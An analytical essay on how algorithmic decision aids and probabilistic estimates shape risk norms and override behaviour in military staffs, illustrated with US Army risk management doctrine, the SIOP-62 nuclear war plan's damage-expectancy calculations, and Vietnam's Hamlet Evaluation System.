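# How algorithmic decision aids affect risk norms and override behaviour in military staff work

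## Staff work, decision aids and acceptable risk

A military staff is the group of officers and analysts who gather information, compare options and draft orders for a commander, who makes the decisions. Armies have long given staffs methods for this work, from printed forms to computer models, and now also give them software that assigns a score or probability to a target, threat or plan. Such a method or program is a decision aid if it scores, ranks or recommends but formally leaves the choice to a person. Its output is a probabilistic recommendation if it includes a probability, a confidence score or an expected number of casualties.

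An officer overrides a decision aid by departing from its advice. Psychologists have often measured how much individuals rely on automated advice, but it is harder to observe whether a whole organisation comes to tolerate more risk as the advice becomes routine. There is little direct evidence, so any account has to draw on doctrine, historical cases and some arithmetic.

### The seven steps of a staff's work

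The US Army's standard method is the military decision-making process, which staffs at battalion level and above use when they have time. *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021), an Army techniques manual, includes risk management in each of the seven steps of the process. One of its sample orders concerns an infantry battalion that lands by helicopter as part of a brigade operation to retake an airfield from insurgents.

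The process starts with receipt of the mission, when the commander and staff read the order from higher headquarters and note how much risk that headquarters will allow. In the second step, mission analysis, they work out what the order requires, which forces they have, what they do not know and what the enemy might do. They also list hazards, which in the airfield example include power lines across the flight route, insurgents covering the landing zone and the chance that the enemy is stronger than expected.

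In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. It roughly compares the two sides' strength and sketches several options, which must differ in more than detail. Each must also be "acceptable", meaning that the risk remaining after precautions may not exceed the level the commander has set. The staff then plays each option through against the enemy's likely responses (course-of-action analysis, or war-gaming) and uses a decision matrix to compare the options against common criteria. In the sixth step, the commander approves one option, alters one or rejects them all. In the seventh, the staff writes and distributes the order.

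Staff can use a decision aid at almost any of these points. During mission analysis, it might estimate where the enemy is or which buildings they use. It might propose courses of action in the third step, simulate them in the fourth and rank them in the fifth. The commander still makes the final choice, even if software has drawn up the list of options. The step at which the aid is used also affects how much work it takes to override. An officer who disagrees with a ranking can pick another row of the matrix, but one who doubts an estimate from mission analysis has to reopen all the work that colleagues have since based on it.

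A sample worksheet in the Army's manual shows how an early estimate feeds into the risk rating. The intelligence section rates one hazard as high because it can collect very little intelligence in an allied brigade's sector and has low confidence in what it knows of the enemy's size, capability and intentions. It proposes sending a military intelligence company there. If a program filled the gap with one confident estimate, the rating might fall even though no new reports had come in from the ground.

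Staffs have practical reasons to want such help. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, division staffs struggle to man their planning cells. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* argues that the seven steps often take more time than a staff has, so the staff explores too few of the possible enemy and friendly actions. It suggests that AI already available could ease the shortage of time.

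### The risk matrix and the authority to accept risk

The U.S. Army defines risk as a chance of loss that depends on probability and severity. Its procedure has five steps: identify the hazards, assess them, develop controls and make risk decisions, implement the controls, then supervise and evaluate. A control is any action that removes a hazard or reduces its risk. In the airfield plan, one control is keeping attack helicopters overhead in case the enemy is stronger than expected.

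To assess a hazard, the staff picks one of five levels of probability and one of four levels of severity. The cell where the two meet in the risk matrix gives the level of risk.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
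| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The matrix is less mathematical than it looks. The manual gives rough numbers for only two of the probability levels. Without proper controls, a "frequent" event will occur given about 500 exposures to the hazard, and a "likely" one given about 1,000. A "seldom" event usually requires several things to go wrong at once. Severity also depends on judgement. Catastrophic outcomes include death, mission failure and "unacceptable" collateral damage, while "significant" collateral damage falls into the lower category of critical, so an officer has to decide whether damage is "unacceptable" or "significant". The Army warns that competence, experience and lessons learned "weigh higher than any set of alphanumeric codes".

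After choosing controls, the staff uses the matrix to rate each hazard again. The new rating is the residual risk, and the commander bases the decision on it. The rating is valid only if the troops carry out the controls.

Who may accept the residual risk depends on the risk tolerance, which is the level of risk the responsible commander is willing to accept. The commander should state it in the order as one of the four levels, so that subordinates know how much risk they may accept without asking. If the residual risk is above that level, the subordinate must pass the decision up the chain of command. The risk-acceptance authority is the rank or office entitled to accept a given level of risk. ATP 5-19 does not set a universal rank for each of the four levels; it leaves that to command policies and to Army or local regulations. For example, a U.S. Army (2019) pamphlet for units in Europe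 has its own chart of who may accept departures from safety standards.

The level of risk determines who has the authority to accept it, so a small change in the staff's opinion of how likely an accident is can change who decides. For example, a hazard that could kill a helicopter crew is a high risk if the staff rates it "seldom", but a medium risk if they rate it "unlikely". A battalion commander with a tolerance of medium may accept the medium risk without asking brigade.

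### Written rules and risk norms

A risk norm is the level of risk that an organisation accepts in practice without special justification, whatever its written rules require. The norm can depart from the rules without this showing in the paperwork. Suppose the rules set a tolerance of medium, and staffs learn to add controls to the worksheet until the residual risk comes out as medium, although everyone knows that tired troops will skip half of those controls. The headquarters is then accepting high risks labelled as medium.

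The U.S. Army recognises that such drift can arise because people tend to neglect controls they have used for a long time, especially after success. In its manual's example, a unit begins a stability mission with strict precautions against roadside bombs, then lets them become less effective after a period without incidents. The Army regards this as complacency, which leaders should counter with discipline and supervision.

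The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more troubling explanation of a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the original design allowed for no such damage. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they judged the damage acceptable, and the range of damage they accepted grew. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. On her account, the engineers largely followed their procedures, so more discipline would have helped little, because a disciplined organisation enforces whatever standard it currently holds.

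### Why a biased officer is not a changed norm

Most research on people and decision aids concerns the errors of individuals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. "Too much" means more than the system's accuracy warrants, so an officer who accepts nearly everything from a very accurate aid may be behaving sensibly.

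The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. An officer who overrides an aid is not necessarily showing aversion, because the officer may know something that the aid does not take into account.

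Errors of omission and commission are failures to meet a fixed standard, whereas a changed norm moves the standard itself. A headquarters might require 90% confidence before it treats a vehicle as hostile. An officer who approves a case because the screen shows 93%, while live video plainly shows a school bus, commits an error of commission, and a reviewer can find it by checking the decision against the rule. After a quiet year, however, everyone in the headquarters might treat 80% as good enough. Officers might still study each case with care, check the video and turn down anything that scores 79%. None of them need be biased, yet the headquarters would be accepting risks that it would have refused a year earlier. Tests of automation bias on soldiers and pilots would not detect this change, because they measure people against a fixed right answer.

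In real organisations, bias and norms are harder to separate, and a bias can become a norm. Kahn and colleagues attribute the UK Post Office's wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers for embezzlement, based on a faulty accounting system, to automation bias. That explanation fits any individual investigator who trusted the accounts over other evidence. But hundreds of prosecutions suggest that the institution's standard of proof had changed, so that a shortfall on the computer was enough. Kahn and colleagues themselves conclude that doctrine, training and certification can embed automation bias in an organisation. Officers trained in such an organisation over-rely on the machine because they are following instructions.

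### How a tool could move the norm

Officers have to interpret a phrase like "unacceptable collateral damage" afresh for each strike. Once an aid gives an expected number of civilian deaths, a headquarters can replace that judgement with a limit and ask only whether the estimate falls below it. This helps officers treat like cases alike and lets superiors check their decisions. Having an estimate can also make an organisation more cautious, since a commander who sees a figure where there used to be none may refuse a strike that would once have gone ahead. But strikes below the limit now need no special justification, so in practice the limit becomes the norm, and whoever changes the limit also changes what counts as tolerable in every later case.

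Such a change can be deliberate. CSET, in a report on decision support for commanders, recommends that forces prepare to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. This is reasonable if someone with the right authority makes the change and somebody records it. It is harder to notice that numbers of very different quality look the same on a screen. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A staff that applies the same threshold to a 0.8 probability that a bomb will penetrate a roof and a 0.8 probability that the men inside are planning an attack has accepted more uncertainty than it may realise.

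Uneventful use can relax the standard for individuals as well as institutions, by the mechanism Vaughan described. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. Nothing went wrong, and he grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A staff that has accepted several hundred recommendations without a mishap is in a similar position, and a short calculation shows how little its record proves.

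Let *p* be the chance that an accepted recommendation ends in failure, and suppose that this chance is the same each time and that the cases are independent. The probability of *n* acceptances without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 300 acceptances without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the record is compatible with a tool that fails once in a hundred uses. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the staff would need 3,000 acceptances without a failure. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle missions without a loss. By the exact formula,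 that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%.

If "frequent" means roughly one harmful event in 500 exposures, as in the Army's benchmarks, a staff facing a frequent hazard would get through 300 exposures without an incident about 55% of the time. The manual tells planners to base probability estimates partly on similar past situations, so after 300 exposures without an incident they may be tempted to enter "unlikely". For a catastrophic outcome, that entry gives a medium risk rating when the correct rating could be extremely high. The decision to accept the risk may then fall to a more junior commander, even though the rules have not changed.

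A clean record is still useful evidence. Three hundred acceptances without a failure all but rule out a failure rate of 5%, and the bound is the worst rate that the record leaves open, not the most likely one. A staff may also have test results or engineering knowledge to add. Relaxing a precaution because good evidence shows it to be unnecessary is a form of learning. The danger is that the staff's confidence grows faster than the evidence. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so three hundred good results from one campaign are weak evidence about the next.

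A tool can also raise the total risk by increasing the number of decisions, even if the risk of each stays the same. Suppose a staff approves ten strikes a week, each with a 1% chance of a grave error. The chance of at least one grave error in a week is a little under 10%. Now suppose software lets the same staff approve 100 strikes a week, and officers apply the same standard to each, so the risk per strike is still 1%. The chance of at least one grave error in a week rises to about 63%, and the expected number rises tenfold, to one a week.

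The norm has not moved if risk is counted per strike, but the organisation now runs ten times the risk per week, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. The U.S. Army recognises that more exposure means more risk, and a commander may rate a mission's risk higher than that of any single hazard in it because several small hazards add up. But when a commander sets the tolerance mission by mission, no single worksheet shows the weekly total.

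### When nobody learns the outcome

All of these calculations depend on the staff recognising failures, which it often cannot do. If aircraft destroy a building because of an 85% estimate that fighters were inside, and no one on the ground examines the rubble, the staff records the strike as uneventful. If the enemy does not attack where an aid predicted an attack, the prediction may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the defences and changed his mind. The staff also cannot observe the results of courses of action that the commander rejected.

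When a staff notices only a fraction *d* of its failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). After 300 acceptances with no noticed failure, the bound is 2% if the staff notices half of its failures and 10% if it notices one in ten. A headquarters that investigates less will therefore have a cleaner record, but that record will be weaker evidence that its failure rate is low.

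The U.S. Army asks units to check after an operation whether the residual risks on the worksheet were correct, keep the forms and share the lessons, because without feedback leaders cannot know whether their forecasts were accurate. This can work well for common accidents, because a unit that drives convoys every day soon learns how often vehicles leave the road. It works badly for rare events, because one operation without an incident cannot show whether a rating of "seldom" was correct. It hardly works at all for overrides. If an officer refuses a strike that the aid recommended, nobody finds out what the strike would have done, so the officer has no outcome to show a superior who asks why.

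## Nuclear war planning: how a required probability of damage set the plan

The staff that wrote the American plan for nuclear war had no outcomes to learn from, because nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers or could rehearse one at full scale. From 1960 on, the planners relied on a calculation instead. They turned the instruction "destroy this target" into a required probability of damage, then assigned weapons until the calculated probability reached the required level.

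SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, was the first plan to combine the nuclear forces of the US Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, gave the job of writing it to a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha, Nebraska. Its director, General Thomas Power, also led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that operated most of the plan's bombers and missiles.

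### From a target to a number of weapons

Damage expectancy is the calculated probability that an assigned weapon destroys its target to the required level. The weapon has to pass four stages, so planners multiply four probabilities:

damage expectancy = P(survives until launch) × P(works) × P(penetrates defences) × P(destroys the target)

Each probability is conditional on the weapon having passed the earlier stages. A missile might have a 0.9 chance of surviving an attack on its base, a 0.9 chance of working, a 0.8 chance of getting past the defences and a 0.9 chance of destroying the target once it arrives. Its overall chance of destroying the target is the product, 0.58, although no single factor is below 0.8. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes damage expectancy as the average damage if the attack "were run many times", although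 nobody could repeat a real attack in this way.

If the planners need a 0.9 probability of damage, they have to send more weapons. If the failures of two such missiles are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.42 × 0.42, or 0.18, and at least one succeeds with a probability of 0.82. For *n* weapons that each have a damage expectancy of *p*, the combined damage expectancy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

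| Weapons on the target | Probability of the required damage | Gain from the last weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Meeting a required damage probability of 0.9 therefore takes three weapons. The gains from adding weapons shrink quickly. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, made this point in December 1960 in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, writing that high requirements reach "the flat part of the curve".

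The same formula gives the number of weapons for any required probability *D*:

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The requirement appears only in the numerator, so changing it has the same proportional effect however effective the weapons are. Averaged over many targets, lowering the requirement from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the number of weapons to 52% of the original, and raising it to 0.99 doubles the number. In February 1961, the Pentagon scientist Herbert York gave nearly the same estimates to Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense. According to William Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004), a collection of declassified papers, York told him that a 70% requirement would halve the force and a 99% requirement would double it.

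The formula overstates the benefit of extra weapons when a single error can make all of them fail. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that intelligence officers have the wrong location for a target. The true probability of damaging it then cannot exceed 0.9, however many missiles are aimed at that location, but the calculated probability rises with each missile added.

The factors also depended partly on opinion. In 1961, a planning staff committee preparing the next plan, SIOP-63, recommended assuming that 2% of bombs would be duds. SAC's representative wanted 5%, and Power chose the higher figure. SAC also wanted to assume that 1% of aircraft would be lost for every 100 nautical miles flown over unknown defences, while the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted no such allowance. Power halved SAC's rate and capped the loss at 10%. For missile warheads, he rejected SAC's 5% dud rate in favour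 of the committee's 2.7%. But in a dispute over bad weather and darkness, he said it was better to err towards pessimism about American capability.

Pessimism of this kind adds weapons to the plan, even though it sounds prudent. If a planner in the example lowers the chance of penetrating the defences from 0.8 to 0.7, three missiles give only a 0.88 probability of damage and the target needs a fourth. General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1959 that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side", which in this calculation always meant using more weapons.

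### What the staff required, and what its critics objected to

Government reviewers blacked out most of the damage figures when they declassified the Joint Chiefs' guidance for SIOP-62, but Burr has reconstructed what they probably were. In his reconstruction, planners had to reach a 90% probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and a 90% probability of moderate damage to military and government headquarters. For urban and industrial targets, they needed a 90% probability of destroying half the industrial floor space. The Chiefs separately required at least a 75% chance that the necessary weapons would reach the point of release.

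The staff went well above that minimum, which made the norm in practice stricter and more destructive than the written rule. Delivery assurance averaged 85%, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), and Burke complained that it was 97% for 202 of the aim points. Under the formula, 85% takes about 37% more weapons than 75%, and 97% takes two and a half times as many as 75%. By April 1961, when the plan took effect, the full force would have sent 3,240 weapons against 1,060 aim points, an average of about three each. McNamara asked how many weapons the staff's criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki and was told three of 80 kilotons each, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki.

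President Eisenhower had worried about excessive destruction since at least 1958. In November 1960 he sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with George Rathjens of Kistiakowsky's staff and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. Kistiakowsky objected to the planners' directives and method, but he reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that they had followed those directives, and that the plan was the best anyone could expect and should go into effect.

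The briefers in Omaha had stressed how objective their procedure was and how much of it ran on computers. Kistiakowsky and his colleagues found that so many steps relied on judgment that they considered the machine calculations "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two important parts of the plan by computer and then redone them by hand. The staff also ranked targets by points, merging one scale for military targets with another for cities, and Burke thought the result had "no real mathematical validity".

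Kistiakowsky also saw that the method could be used to argue for more weapons. Planners might later apply the same inefficient procedure to the smaller force left after a Soviet attack, calculate poor results, and present them as "evidence" that the country had too few weapons. He told Eisenhower that the damage criteria led to overkill and to unjustified force requirements. He thought it excessive to send five weapons at a bomber base in retaliation, when the bombers might already have left. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the briefing had frightened the devil out of him. The historian David Rosenberg concluded in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) that the president had come to suspect that the plan was "an engine generating escalating force requirements".

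According to Strategic Air Command, Power attributed Kistiakowsky's conclusions to "a lack of complete familiarization with procedures employed by JSTPS", his own planning staff. This is hard to accept, because the Atlantic command's representative on that staff knew the procedures well and essentially agreed with Kistiakowsky. The staff's better answer came from a Defense Atomic Support Agency study of the damage that the alert force (the bombers and missiles ready for immediate launch) would do to industry. The study found that this force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the level in the guidance. Burr points out that it considered only one weapon on each facility, whereas the plan often assigned several.

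Even a perfect study of this kind would not have settled the dispute, because the staff was showing that the plan met the requirement, while the critics were saying that the requirement was too high. A calculation based on a 90% requirement cannot show whether 70% would be enough. Power told the Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. The Chiefs wrote new guidance anyway, giving the president more options, but they kept a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and similar targets. For the plan after that, SIOP-64, the figure for top-priority targets rose to 95%, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018).

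### Counting blast and leaving out fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings by blast and by heat, which can start many fires at once. These may merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford University, found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American planners had calculated blast damage for decades but never systematically included fire. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, reports her "very conservative estimate" that fire doubles the damage a modern weapon does. In her example of a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon, the fire covers 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than blast would wreck.

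Eden attributes the omission to organisational routine. Air Force analysts had gained their experience in the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, where they concentrated on blast, and their studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced the habit. By the early 1950s they had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to each type of structure quite accurately, and they refined it with data from that decade's nuclear tests. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, engineers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the effect of blast alone. Each round of work improved the analysts' predictions of blast damage but not of fire damage, and secrecy kept most outsiders from asking why.

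The planners themselves gave a different reason, that fire was too unpredictable to count. It depends on the weather, on what there is to burn and on civil defence. In a study of June 1961, Power's staff wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" and gave Nagasaki as a case where none had. Eden, following the physicist Theodore Postol, argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, which the sides of its valley channelled uphill. As early as 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, had predicted that a five-megaton bomb on a city would produce a firestorm as far as four miles out.

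The planners' reason has some force, because it is sensible to leave out an effect that might not happen if a commander demands a guaranteed minimum of damage. Power also left out the loss of low-flying aircraft to unknown hazards, which would have increased the number of weapons, because nobody could determine an accurate figure. But he kept the allowance for weather and darkness, as the Chiefs' guidance required, though he admitted that nobody could prove the judgments behind it. Uncertainty alone therefore did not decide what went into the calculation, and it does not explain why engineers spent the 1950s keeping fire out of their tests when they might have measured it. Eden's account explains both, as well as why fire stayed uncertain for so long.

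Leaving out fire added more weapons for some targets than for others. Suppose that blast alone would destroy a factory complex in only 60% of arrivals, with the other factors as before. One weapon then has a damage expectancy of 0.39, and the planners need five to reach 0.9. If counting fire raises that 60% to 90%, they need three. Where blast alone already gives 90%, as in the first example, they would still need three even if fire made destruction certain on arrival, because two would reach only 0.88. In such cases, however, the planners could have used smaller warheads or spaced the aim points further apart.

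In the late 1970s the physicist Harold Brode began trying to include fire in damage predictions. He and Richard Small argued in a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency that a nuclear explosion reliably starts a very large number of fires, and that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. During the 1980s his group developed a method that would have combined the two in one set of vulnerability numbers. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. He still thought fire was unpredictable, but he also saw no need to predict it, saying "to my mind, fire is gravy". Writing in 2004, Burr mentions apparently more favourable interest at the Pentagon in the late 1990s, but the documents were still classified at the time.

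Colley's remark is reasonable if the only danger is that a target might survive, since any fire is then a bonus. But treating fire that way is a large error for someone estimating how many people the attack would kill or how few weapons would be enough.

### The risks inside and outside the calculation

The planners measured only one risk at every step, that of failing to destroy the target. If the probability of destroying it was too low at any aim point, they changed the route, the aircraft or the number of weapons. They had no comparable figure for the risk of causing too much damage. In the example with three missiles, each has a 0.65 chance of reaching the target area and exploding, so the chance that at least two explode there is 72%. Burke objected that the staff scored a miss as zero, although, as he put it, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

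The staff calculated fallout over friendly and neutral countries, for which the Chiefs had set limits. But in doing so it assumed that only one weapon would explode at each aim point, even where it had assigned several to be sure of the damage. For SIOP-63 the Chiefs told the planners to add up the doses, and the totals exceeded the limits at some monitoring points even after the planners had reduced warhead sizes and raised the height of the explosions. The Chiefs still approved the plan in June 1962, but they asked Power to keep trying to meet the limits and told their own staff to re-examine them. Burr suggests that the fallout limits may have conflicted with the damage requirement, and that the damage requirement took priority.

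The declassified criteria for SIOP-62 contain no limit on deaths in the countries under attack, although later air campaigns used such limits. Estimates of the total are correspondingly imprecise, and two of them differ by about 70 million people. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, while the journalist Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy papers on the plan, put the deaths from the full force at 285 million. Planners, by contrast, argued over whether 2% or 5% of the bombs would be duds. The planning staff's own estimates are also likely to be too low, because they left out fire.

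The calculation also could not show whether a target belonged on the list. At a briefing in December 1960, according to Kaplan, the Marine Corps commandant, General David Shoup, asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that it was not a good plan if it killed millions of Chinese when it was not even their war.

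### Who could challenge the method

A planner in Omaha who thought two weapons enough for a target could not assign only two if the calculated probability of damage was 0.83 and the requirement was 0.9. The Joint Chiefs set the requirement, so a planner who disagreed with it had to persuade them to change it. By 13 September 1960 the staff had a written policy on differences of opinion and dissents, which Blouin and Ingelido sent to the Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. The Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives used their right to object in June 1961, writing that the planned attack was too destructive and the method essentially unchanged. Power forwarded their comments with his own study, in which he assured the Chiefs that his staff had improved the method.

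More senior critics had little time or information. Thomas Gates, McNamara's predecessor as secretary of defense, had his military assistant write to Power on 23 November 1960 that counting only blast might be inflating the number of weapons. Gates and the Chiefs then met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December to review the plan. Gates and naval officers asked nearly all the questions. Burke told his admirals that the group had approved the plan based on Power's presentation, without studying it, and that the target list was not yet available. Burke supported approval because Navy officers had worked on the plan and he expected to correct the next one. Eisenhower had the authority to order a change, but he received Kistiakowsky's report less than two months before he left office.

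Outside checks were harder because Air Force officers held every key post on the planning staff except deputy director, and most of them also had jobs at SAC. Vice Admiral Roy Johnson, who became deputy director in 1962, said in retirement that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and justified a larger budget. He was from a rival service and was speaking almost twenty years later, but SAC did stand to gain, since a higher damage requirement meant more bombers and missiles for it. Burke wanted a group in Washington to test the plan in a war game, because planners who tested their own plan would be "inspecting themselves".

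In August 1961 the Navy sent Omaha the results of its own simulation of SIOP-62. Power called its assumptions unrealistic and complained that civilian organisations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped the war games that his staff was playing by hand, had the material destroyed and asked the Chiefs to stop other commands from running games that involved SAC's forces. The Chiefs let commanders keep evaluating the parts of the plan that directly concerned them, but barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. Through the 1980s, presidents kept asking for more choice over the level of destruction, yet the planning staff still did not face civilian scrutiny, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020).

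## Vietnam: scoring hamlets by computer

American officers in South Vietnam had a real war to check their figures against, unlike the nuclear planners in Omaha. The figures were still hard to check, because they were meant to measure how well a government controlled its own countryside. From January 1967, under the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), American advisers gave monthly grades to hamlets (small settlements, several of which make up a village), and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. From 1970, a computer program also calculated the grades.

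The grades described progress in pacification, the effort to bring rural people under the Saigon government's authority and away from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They did not prescribe any action, so override here mainly concerns who could change a grade and with what consequences.

### From a hamlet to a letter grade

In autumn 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the CIA to find a better way of measuring pacification. Daddis (2009) writes in *No Sure Victory*, a serving army officer's dissertation on how the US Army measured its progress, that the older reports were so unreliable that villages moved from government to Viet Cong control through "administrative reevaluations". The CIA started from a matrix that the Marines had drawn up in the northern provinces. It tested the new system in the field and revised it after comments from the Military Assistance Command,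 Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon.

Each month the district adviser filled in the worksheet, giving every hamlet in his district 18 grades from A (best) to E (worst). Nine grades concerned security, which covered Viet Cong military and political activity and the hamlet's own defences. The other nine concerned development, such as local government, schools, medical care and public works. In an A hamlet, the Viet Cong had gone, government officials lived there and people's welfare needs were met. In an E hamlet, the officials were ineffective and slept elsewhere. A further category covered hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled.

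MACV's computer combined the 18 grades into one overall rating. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) did the equivalent in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, a test that the Army commissioned from the Simulmatics Corporation. They averaged the grades, counting an A as 5 and an E as 1. A hamlet with a D for every security indicator and a B for every development indicator then scores 3, the same as a hamlet with a C for everything. A reader who sees only the overall rating cannot tell that high development grades are offsetting poor security.

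Staff at province level reviewed the worksheets and sent them on to Saigon. More than 250 advisers covered an average of 37 hamlets each, so a typical adviser had to decide 666 grades a month. The system produced about 90,000 pages of reports a month. At one type of MACV conference briefing, staff officers showed General William Westmoreland, the American commander, 65 charts on the progress of the war. In Washington, the Pentagon's systems analysts looked for other figures, such as Viet Cong tax collection, to compare with the grades. MACV also gave the results to the press before confirming them, although it cautioned internally that they might not be reliable until mid-1967.

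### How far other people agreed with the advisers

Pool and colleagues began their fieldwork in August 1967. They chose 40 districts, 18% of those that had advisers, to cover a range of terrain and security. Teams of one Special Forces officer and one civilian analyst questioned the advisers and promised them anonymity. In 28 of the districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts turned these interviews into grades using the system's own criteria, added a set of grades based on their own reading of the interviews, and compared all three sets with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

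| Grades compared with the advisers' | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | not measured | not measured |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. They thought it reasonably reliable for security trends, but not yet for single indicators in single hamlets. This reading is generous, because a correlation of 0.53 means one set of grades accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other, and the share is below 1% for the villagers' grades. Advisers and villagers came within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%, because advisers had rated over four-fifths of these hamlets B or C.

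There are two reasons to think the true agreement was better. The students usually spoke to only five to seven people in a hamlet, so the comparison grades also contained a good deal of error. The teams also stayed out of the E hamlets and those under Viet Cong control, which were too dangerous to visit. Leaving out the worst cases narrows the range of grades, which usually lowers a correlation.

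Shared sources could also have inflated the agreement. Three-quarters of the advisers named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs. A hamlet chief who told the adviser and the student the same story would have raised the correlation whether or not the story was true. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured reliability, meaning agreement between observers, because nobody had a standard of true pacification against which to test validity.

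Their confidence in the trends is harder to accept. They had surveyed each hamlet once, and they argued that steady optimism among advisers would raise every month's grades equally and leave the trend intact. But if advisers became more reluctant over time to report bad news, the trend itself would be wrong.

### What happened to advisers who lowered a grade

Advisers were more optimistic overall than the other observers. Their average rating was more than one letter higher than the analysts' in seven of the 28 districts, and more than one letter lower in only one. But Pool and colleagues concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings, and they found no upward drift over an adviser's tour.

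Several officers remembered it differently. One who worked in the pacification programme told Daddis in 2008 that there was "a bit of grade creep" even when little had changed. Lieutenant Mickey Hutchins lowered his hamlets' security grades after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and promptly had to explain himself to several colonels. Another officer, after a similar response, said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. In May 1967, after a briefing on the system, Westmoreland wrote in his journal that reports again seemed distorted towards optimism.

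These accounts are compatible with the survey. The pressure that officers described mostly discouraged advisers from reporting declines. If security worsened and an adviser left the grade unchanged, a search for rising grades would find nothing.

It is less certain why advisers as a group were too optimistic. Colonels questioned at least one officer, and another officer said he would hesitate next time, but it is an inference that most advisers raised their grades to protect their careers. Fear of superiors should have pushed up both the development and the security grades, yet in Pool's sample only the development grades were too optimistic, and the security grades were if anything slightly pessimistic. Many advisers may simply have believed what they were told. In 70% of districts, they said their only sources besides their own observations were Vietnamese, and only 18 of the 40 had any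 command of the language. A hamlet chief who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans had good reason to be careful about what he told an adviser.

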